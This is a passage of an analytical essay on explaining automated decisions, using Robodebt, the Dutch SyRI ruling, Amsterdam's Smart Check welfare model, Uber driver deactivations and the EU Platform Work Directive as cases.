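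By this reasoning, a good simple model probably exists, but someone still has to find it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition whose organisers wrongly believed that no accurate interpretable model existed for their data. The search can also be slow. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most of the decisions discussed here, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of the data were little help in choosing one. A bank that buys an opaque model after getting a poor result from one simple method has therefore not shown that it needed an opaque model.

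Standard simple models are not always the most accurate, however. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested and only equalled one of them, logistic regression, on another. A defendant probably could not follow the network's calculation by hand, and designers' tests of their own methods tend to overstate how well they perform. Still, the claim that a simple model is just as accurate needs testing on each new problem. Researchers have tested it several times for predicting rearrest in Broward County, and COMPAS has shown no advantage that would justify its secrecy.

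### What a checkable calculation leaves open

An interpretable model guarantees that someone with the inputs can follow the calculation and confirm the result, but only if the owner publishes the model. A defendant can't check even a three-rule model if it is secret. With a published model, the Houston teachers would still have needed the statewide test data to check their scores, which might have raised privacy problems that no change of formula could solve.

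The calculation can be correct even if the inputs are false or the model predicts the wrong thing. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data usually record who was arrested. Suppose 40% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend, and the police catch half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are 20% and 10%, and a transparent model would rate people in the first district twice as dangerous. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with 25,918 felony cases from one American county. The researchers had to simulate who had reoffended, because nobody observes reoffending directly.

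Houston's scores raised a similar doubt. Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving students and of students still learning English were at risk of lower ratings. If that was a flaw in the measure, a teacher who correctly recomputed her score would have got the same unfair result.

Even a sound prediction can be used for the wrong purpose. A score that helps a probation officer choose a treatment programme does not measure how much punishment someone deserves, which is why the Wisconsin court forbade judges to use it to set the length of a sentence. People can decide whether a use is appropriate only by debating its purpose, and a public body may still drop an interpretable model that it has built and tested carefully.

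## Two welfare systems that could be explained and still failed

A public body can do serious harm with a rule that anyone could follow. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had been overpaid welfare, used a rule that fits in one sentence. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which looked for welfare applications that might contain mistakes, used a statistical model that was easier to understand than most. Robodebt turned out to be unlawful, and Amsterdam abandoned its model after a few months of live use.

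### Half a year's wages spread over a whole year

In Australia, a person's welfare payment for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took her income for the tax year from the tax office's records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the averaged income would have entitled her to a smaller payment, the government treated the difference as a debt.

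Suppose a student claims benefits from July to December and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. In January she starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight. Over the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June, she earns A$26,000, all of it in the last 13 fortnights. Averaging this over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 when she had no job.

To see how this becomes a debt, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (The real rates were more complicated.) On the averaged income she should have received

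600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 a fortnight

She actually received A$600, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in all, even though she owes nothing. Another person might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed from July to December and reported no income. That person would owe A$5,200. The tax office has the same A$26,000 on record for both, so the rule produces the same debt for each.

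Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. An expert who wrote a report for the government's later inquiry explained in The Conversation that the many recipients who did not work standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. Students were particularly unlikely to, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

An official could have fully explained the student's debt in a short paragraph, and the explanation would have been faithful because it would have described how the scheme calculated the figure. She could have checked the arithmetic by hand, which neither Eric Loomis nor the Houston teachers could do with their scores. The real letters were much worse, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised them in 2017 for leaving out important information. Clearer letters would have helped more people spot the mistake, but they would not have made the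 debts lawful.

### Who had to prove the debt

A person owed the government money only if it had paid her more than her entitlement, which depended on her income in each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote that the scheme's use of income averaging "neither produced accurate results nor complied with" the legal rules for calculating income.

The government therefore needed evidence of a debt, but in practice the scheme left recipients to disprove it. The Department of Human Services asked them to explain the gap between the two income figures, in some cases for years as far back as 2010–11. Anyone who did not reply, or could no longer find their payslips or bank statements, could receive a debt calculated from the average alone. The department had the legal power to request those payslips from employers itself.

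In November 2019 the government conceded Deanna Amato's test case against one of these debts. The Federal Court declared that the averaged figure could not satisfy an official that she owed the money.

The gap between averaged and reported income was still a fair reason to review a case. Huang and Grote's two standards of proof for appeals, one for triggering a review and one for overturning a decision, fit the government's position rather well. The gap met the first standard because it pointed to a possible error, but the department treated it as if it met the standard for overturning the original payment.

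People who challenged their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept sending the same kind of debt notice to other people. This strongly supports Kolářová and Schmude's argument that individual challenges cannot by themselves fix a systemic fault.

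The government also had warnings. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

By then the scheme had run for about four and a half years and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims.

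Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission, which heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In the preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and says there seemed to have been little interest in whether the scheme was legal. Witnesses described officials who ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices also gave evidence.

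The government agreed in 2020 to settle a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 for each person affected. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to challenge the first settlement.

### A simple decision tree that nobody could check

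Dutch judges had to rule on a system that the government also described as simple but refused to show to anyone. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) combined records from bodies such as the tax authority, benefit agencies and municipalities to find people who might be committing fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how a foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, compared the combined data with a list of risk indicators, and restored the names of people who looked suspicious. The bureau then sent their details to the ministry for a second analysis, which could lead to a risk report.

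Human rights and privacy groups sued, and a trade union joined them. The government told the Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI used a "simple decision tree". Each indicator added points to a person's total, less probable indicators added more, and only people whose total reached a cut-off became potential hits. The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. It would not disclose the model, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

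The judges replied that they could not check whether the description was true. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years without any legal requirement to tell them about it. SyRI had so far operated only in what officials regarded as problem districts, and the court saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background. Without seeing the indicators, the court could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk.

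On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It found the intrusion unjustified because the legislation was too hard to verify and did too little to limit the data that officials could use. The government did not appeal, according to ESCR-Net.

The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a sufficiently important purpose, and it did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. It refused to order the government to publish the model, and left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for secrecy. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that little can be inferred from the judgment about automated fraud detection in general.

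A government that wanted to keep looking for fraud could therefore build a system that outsiders could verify. That would have been a real improvement on SyRI, but verification only helps people find out what is wrong with a system. Anyone could have checked Robodebt's rule and found that it charged people for money they did not owe.

### Fifteen features in Amsterdam

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019, and its officials knew about the Dutch scandals over welfare algorithms. The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* investigated the project after the city gave them several versions of the model. Their joint account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

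Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application for benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate instead, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find mistakes. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

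The model was an explainable boosting machine. A model of this type learns a separate curve for each feature, which shows how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the result. In its basic form, it adds up the contributions and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)))

Here b is a fixed starting value, x₁ to x₁₅ are the applicant's features, and f₁ to f₁₅ are the curves. The 15 features included earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Smart Check flagged an application for investigation if its score was above 0.56.

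Suppose that b and 13 of an applicant's features add up to −0.2, an earlier claim adds 0.3, and her number of addresses adds another 0.3. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60, so the model flags her. Without the contribution from her addresses, the total would be 0.1 and the score 0.52, and the model would not flag her. An official could tell her this without the post hoc methods that opaque models need, and no one would argue about whether the explanation was faithful.

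The city also did much of what advisers on responsible AI recommend. It left gender, nationality and postcodes out of the model. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer, an outside data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. It published an entry for the model on the *Researchworthiness* page of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. According to that entry, the model only gave advice, and an employee checked every flag before anyone started a full investigation.

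The training data were a weaker part of the design. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the people who had chosen and judged those cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively. An applicant could see exactly how her addresses raised her score without learning whether past investigators had been right about people with several addresses.

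### Four ways to count the same mistakes

Before deploying the model, the city tested it on recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures of how the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

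| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

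The city chose the second measure, arguing that groups should share the burden of needless investigations equally. That reason is humane, since investigations can be distressing. But an honest applicant would probably care more about the third measure, her chance of being flagged if nothing is wrong with her application. The non-Dutch figure was about 70% higher than the Dutch figure on the third measure, and about 30% higher on the second.

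Closing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. Suppose the city had improved the model so that it wrongly flagged only 13.70% of non-Dutch applicants, the same as for Dutch ones, while still flagging the 35.36% it had rightly flagged. It would then have flagged 49.06% of non-Dutch applicants in total, and the share of those flags that were wrong would have fallen to 27.9% (13.70 / 49.06). For Dutch applicants that share would still have been 39.60%, so the gap on the fourth measure would have grown from about 6 percentage points to about 12.

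When the true rate of problems differs between groups, no real model is accurate enough to avoid such trade-offs, so the city had to decide which gap mattered most. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-offs mathematically guaranteed in this case, which is slightly too strong, because a model that made no mistakes would have no gap on the last three measures.

Explainability helped with some of the bias. When the project team showed the proposed features to a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, members objected to year of birth, and the team removed it. The bias by nationality was harder to see because nationality was not a feature, so none of the 15 curves represented it. The city found that bias by counting mistakes in each group, which it could have done just as well with an opaque model. The curves could then have helped engineers find which features were responsible, but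 they could not have shown which row of the table the city should equalise.

### The live pilot

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. In tests, the new version wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

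Smart Check then processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a bias the city had never tested for. The model increased the number of investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for a population in which problems were much rarer than in the training data.

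The city's own account, on its site Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The difference between the accounts is hard to resolve because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the old process during the pilot, which left the city without a direct comparison.

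"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead, chance would be a poor explanation for the same relative gap. Either way, the city could not show that the model was fair, which it had made a condition for continuing.

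In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Choosing between the rows of that table means deciding how to share a burden, which is a question of distributive justice. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns proposes judging a decision-maker's justifications by the ideal of public reason. This idea from political philosophy holds that rules that bind everyone need reasons that all reasonable people could accept, even if they disagree about religion or morality. For an automated system, this covers both what counts as good evidence and which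 goals and values the system should serve.

Robodebt fails this test on its evidence alone. People with very different views on welfare could agree that the government should recover money it has overpaid, but nobody could reasonably accept that a yearly total proves what someone earned in a particular fortnight. SyRI fails because the government withheld the information people needed to assess its reasons.

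Smart Check is a harder case. A non-Dutch applicant could argue that honest people should face the same risk of investigation whatever their passport, while a Dutch applicant could argue that a flag should be equally reliable whoever receives it. Both arguments appeal to equal treatment, and a reasonable person could accept either. Public reason would rule out investigating more migrants because an official disliked them, but it does not seem to settle which applicant is right.

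When several measures of fairness are reasonable, it matters a great deal who chooses between them. In Amsterdam, the people developing the model chose. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member from the Green Party, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. IJmker thinks that questions such as what counts as bias are political and that no checklist can answer them. If the council had voted, the people who lost out would have known whom to hold responsible for the choice, although the vote would not have made either measure correct.

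### The objection to checking people at all

The Participation Council, the recipients' council that had objected to year of birth, had up to 15 members. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in the autumn of 2021. They explained the system's purpose, data, parameters and bias analysis, and answered questions. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

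The council's main objection was that the city would be processing everyone's personal data to find a small minority, which it considered disproportionate. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would be about 48 people in a pilot of 1,600 applications. The council also complained that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control.

The city's reply was serious, because it was already checking every application by hand and many of the resulting investigations found nothing. A better way of choosing cases could have spared honest people. The city was also looking for mistakes, not just fraud, which makes the 3% figure less decisive. But this reply accepts the existing level of suspicion, which the council disputed. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork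 instead.

Nothing suggests that a better explanation of the model would have changed the council's mind. The city's explanation had helped the council object more precisely, and the city followed the council's advice about features but rejected its advice about the purpose. Similarly, the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

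Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and opposed the pilot, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Such a system could use the same type of model and many of the same records, and officials could explain it in the same way. Its mistakes would do much less harm, because a person it wrongly selected might get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

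Amsterdam now relies on its caseworkers again. The city's own analysis showed that they wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often than others, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Asked by reporters, van der Vliet said that the existing system discriminated too and that the council had always said so.

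## Uber's deactivated drivers

Uber, the ride-hailing company whose European headquarters are in Amsterdam, closed several drivers' accounts for fraud without speaking to any of them. Two long disputes followed. Drivers from the United Kingdom and Portugal went to court in Amsterdam to find out why Uber had closed their accounts. Separately, a complaint from French drivers led the Dutch data protection authority to fine the company €824,990,000.

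### Cut off for fraud

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the main appeal judgment, Uber notified the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had broken its terms by committing fraud. Nobody contacted them in person or heard their side, and they lost significant income.

A notice like this gives the conclusion without the evidence. Uber has suspended drivers on suspicion of taking needless detours to raise the fare. Suppose its software flags a driver for three long trips, one of them on an evening when the police had closed a road. His trip data may look just like a cheat's. He is probably the only person who can explain the detour, but to do so he has to know which trips Uber means.

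The case involved four drivers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Investigation into Uber regarding automated individual decision-making*. They asked for the personal data behind the decisions and for an explanation of any automated decision-making. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, backed the litigation.

Drivers also brought two linked cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, a rival company. In the Uber case, which WageIndicator also summarises, British drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reports that Ola had given its drivers some files and documents, and general information in a privacy statement. The drivers wanted a wider range of data in a common electronic format, the names of those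 who had received it, and confirmation of whether Ola made automated decisions about them.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's main defence in the deactivation case, that its risk team in Krakow had investigated each driver by hand after the software signalled possible fraud. On that account, the decisions were not solely automated, so the drivers had no right under the GDPR to learn the software's logic.

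In a separate case, however, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had accused of irregular trips or of using software to manipulate its app. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the judgment to 14 April 2021. The court gave judgment by default because Uber had not appeared, so the order is little indication of how judges would have ruled after hearing Uber's evidence.

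### A symbolic review

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on Uber's risk team. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, the judges found that the team's reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". They had seen no case in which the team, after a first warning and a temporary block, spoke to the driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent.

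The court sensibly expected Uber to show that its reviews were real. An outsider can hardly prove that an employee in Krakow only clicked to confirm what the software had found, but Uber could have produced the employee's notes, or figures on how often the team disagreed with the software.

Because the decisions counted as solely automated, Uber owed the drivers an explanation. It had to give them the personal data it had based the deactivations on, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and Uber had used them lawfully. The order also required Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons, but it did not restore their accounts.

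Uber and Ola had both argued that information about their fraud detection was a trade secret and would help people evade it. The second argument has some merit, because if drivers knew that the software ignored detours of less than 500 metres, some would take detours just under that length. But a company can tell a driver which trips looked suspicious without revealing its thresholds. The court held that withholding the information was disproportionate, given the effect of unexplained automated dismissals on workers.

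On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber still had not complied and had sent only more information about the human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says that the drivers got nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight "into its business and revenue model".

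The ruling concerned two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber owed them €4,000 a day in penalties, which had reached €584,000, or 146 days' worth. The union was not a neutral source, but Faragher (2023), in *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*, gives the same figures. The judge refused to cap the penalties because they gave Uber a reason to comply. The two drivers had won in court, but more than two and a half years after the first ruling they still did not know how the software had assessed them.

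### The fine of August 2026

The second dispute began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch authority investigated because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million over its information for drivers and €290 million over sending data outside the EU.

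EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the number of French drivers as 171 and the period as 2018 to 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, and it imposed the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

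| | The court case | The fine |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Four in the main case; the penalties concern two, from the UK and Portugal | 171 in France |
| Decisions | Deactivation for alleged fraud | Temporary suspension for suspected fraud or low ratings; permanent deactivation for persistently low ratings |
| GDPR provisions | Mainly Article 15, the right to data and to the logic of automated decisions | Article 22, the ban on such decisions, and Article 13, the duty to inform people |
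| Human involvement | A review that the court found little more than symbolic | None |
| Result | An order to explain, then penalties owed to the drivers | A fine payable to the state |

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber also said its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. Uber added that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. That statement does not cover temporary suspensions, though the Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026.

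Even if Uber loses its appeal, the fine will not give any of the 171 drivers an explanation of why the system suspended them or replace the income they lost.

### What an explanation could have fixed

A driver like the one with the three long trips mainly lacks facts, and an explanation can supply them. It is hard to say how often that would save an account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from another legal system, but they suggest mistakes are common enough to be worth looking for.

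Deactivations for low ratings are a harder problem. Uber could tell a driver that his average was 4.55 and the cut-off was 4.60. That explanation would be faithful and easy to check, but it would not help him if passengers gave lower marks to drivers with a foreign accent. He could not detect this from his own ratings, because an average 0.05 below the cut-off looks like ordinary bad luck.

A union with data from many drivers could. Suppose drivers' averages have a standard deviation of 0.13, and the union compares 500 drivers who have an accent with 500 who do not. The standard error of the difference is

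0.13 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.008

A gap of 0.05 would be about six times that, far too large to attribute to chance. The union would then have reason to investigate, though it would still have to rule out other differences between the groups, such as working hours or routes.

The drivers also needed more than information. They needed money to live on during the case, and a lawyer and an organisation prepared to sue a multinational company in a foreign country. To see what Uber would not show them, they needed a court or regulator that could punish it for refusing. A driver who proved that his three trips were innocent would still need someone with the authority to reopen his account.

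### Explanations owed to a whole community

An employer that can end someone's income with a notice has a good deal of power, and Seth Lazar's argument for explanations starts from that kind of power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems that exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Both companies and states use such systems.

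Lazar argues that new or newly intense power needs more than a good purpose to be acceptable. Whoever holds it must also be entitled to it and exercise it through proper procedures. These two conditions protect individual liberty, people's standing as equals, and their ability to govern themselves together. Power that governs people must also meet a condition Lazar calls publicity, which requires that reasonably competent members of the governed community be able to determine that those two conditions are met. They can do so only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions. Some duties to explain are therefore democratic duties, owed to the community as a whole.

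This gives a claim to people whom Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy might help less directly. A driver with a perfect record could ask Uber how its fraud detection works, how many accounts it closes by mistake and who reviews them, even if the answers would not affect her own plans. She would have learned none of this from the April 2023 order, which granted information only to the drivers who had sued.

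A case against the food delivery company Deliveroo shows why the wider audience matters. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the company's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. "You missed two shifts" would have been a true explanation for any of those riders. The fault lay in the rule, which treated strikers like riders who had simply not turned up, and this mattered to every rider who might want to strike.

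Uber arguably governs its drivers, because it allocates their work, sets the fares, monitors them and punishes them. It is fair to doubt this, since a driver may be able to switch to another app, and most people accept that an ordinary employer may dismiss staff without explaining itself to the public. The argument is strongest in cities where one or two apps control most of the rides, because drivers there have little chance to switch, and it is fairly weak for a small platform with many competitors.

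It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Passengers have an interest in strict checks on fraud, and they may judge the same explanation differently from drivers. A general account of the system would not have told the driver with the three long trips which trips Uber meant, so he would also need an explanation of his own case.

### The burden on the weaker party

Other critics accept that individuals should get explanations but doubt that many will be able to use them. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to exercise a right to explanation. They put more hope in duties that organisations must meet without anyone asking, such as assessing a system's risks before using it. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argued that the ideal of transparency can leave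 individuals to find information, interpret it and work out why it matters, and that disclosure may change nothing if they have no power to act on it.

The Uber litigation supports most of this. Four drivers, backed by a union, a specialist organisation and a lawyer, won in the Court of Appeal, but Uber still withheld the explanation. A driver acting alone would probably have given up much earlier.

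But individual rights can also provide evidence for a collective claim. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over how it sets pay and allocates rides. According to its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation used access requests to collect data on actual rides and gave the data to the economic consultancy Oxera. Oxera provisionally estimates that the automated system reduced hourly earnings for 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data, by an average of €7,508 a year, and that 66.7% of those in the British data lost an average of £5,337.

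These figures come from a claimant, and drivers who request their data may be the ones who already suspect a loss. The figures also imply that about half of the Dutch drivers did not lose out, so some drivers may have an interest in keeping a system that others want stopped. Still, no single driver could have made such an estimate from their own records.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who work through apps, including the self-employed, and regulates decisions that software has "taken or supported". A company therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing to an employee who looked at the result, as Uber did in 2021.

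*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) allows only a human to decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and can discuss them with a contact person trained and authorised to do so. They can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

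The directive also gives rights to groups.

- Platforms must tell workers' representatives in detail which data and main parameters their systems use, and how much each parameter counts.
- They must consult those representatives before they introduce such a system or change it substantially. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country has to pay for an expert to advise the representatives, if the cost is proportionate.
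- Representatives take part in an evaluation of the effects of automated decisions at least every two years.
- Unions and similar organisations can go to court for workers, and judges can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence while protecting it from wider release.
- Workers must have a private channel through which they can contact one another and their representatives.

A union with these rights could learn how a fraud detector worked before it flagged anyone. This is closer to what Lazar asks for than a letter to a driver who has lost his account, though the explanation would still not go to the public. Representatives of self-employed workers get fewer of these rights, and only where data protection is at stake.

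The rule that a human must decide could produce another symbolic review. The directive does not require this person to hear the driver first, nor does it specify how much time to spend on a case. National courts will need something like the Amsterdam judges' test to determine whether the person made the decision or merely approved an automated one.

The deadlines do not fit together well either. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends a driver on 1 March, and he asks for a review on the 8th. The platform has until the 22nd to reply, but it should have corrected the decision by the 15th, because that deadline runs from the decision rather than the request.

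A more serious gap is that the rights to an explanation and a review do not apply to "business users" as defined in a separate EU regulation on online platforms. Companies may well argue that their self-employed drivers are business users. Uber would have some difficulty arguing this, because the CJEU ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service and is more than an online intermediary.

### Four countries out of 27

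Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

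Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft the day before the deadline, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late. According to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the government to present a bill, citing an "urgent need for action". Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law, although the directive says that it is not a valid ground for reducing workers' protection.

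The Commission can take governments that are late in implementing a directive to the CJEU, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. That will not help a driver in Berlin who loses his account this month, because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. For now he has to rely on the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did. The platform work directive covers only work performed in the EU, so it will not help drivers in London.
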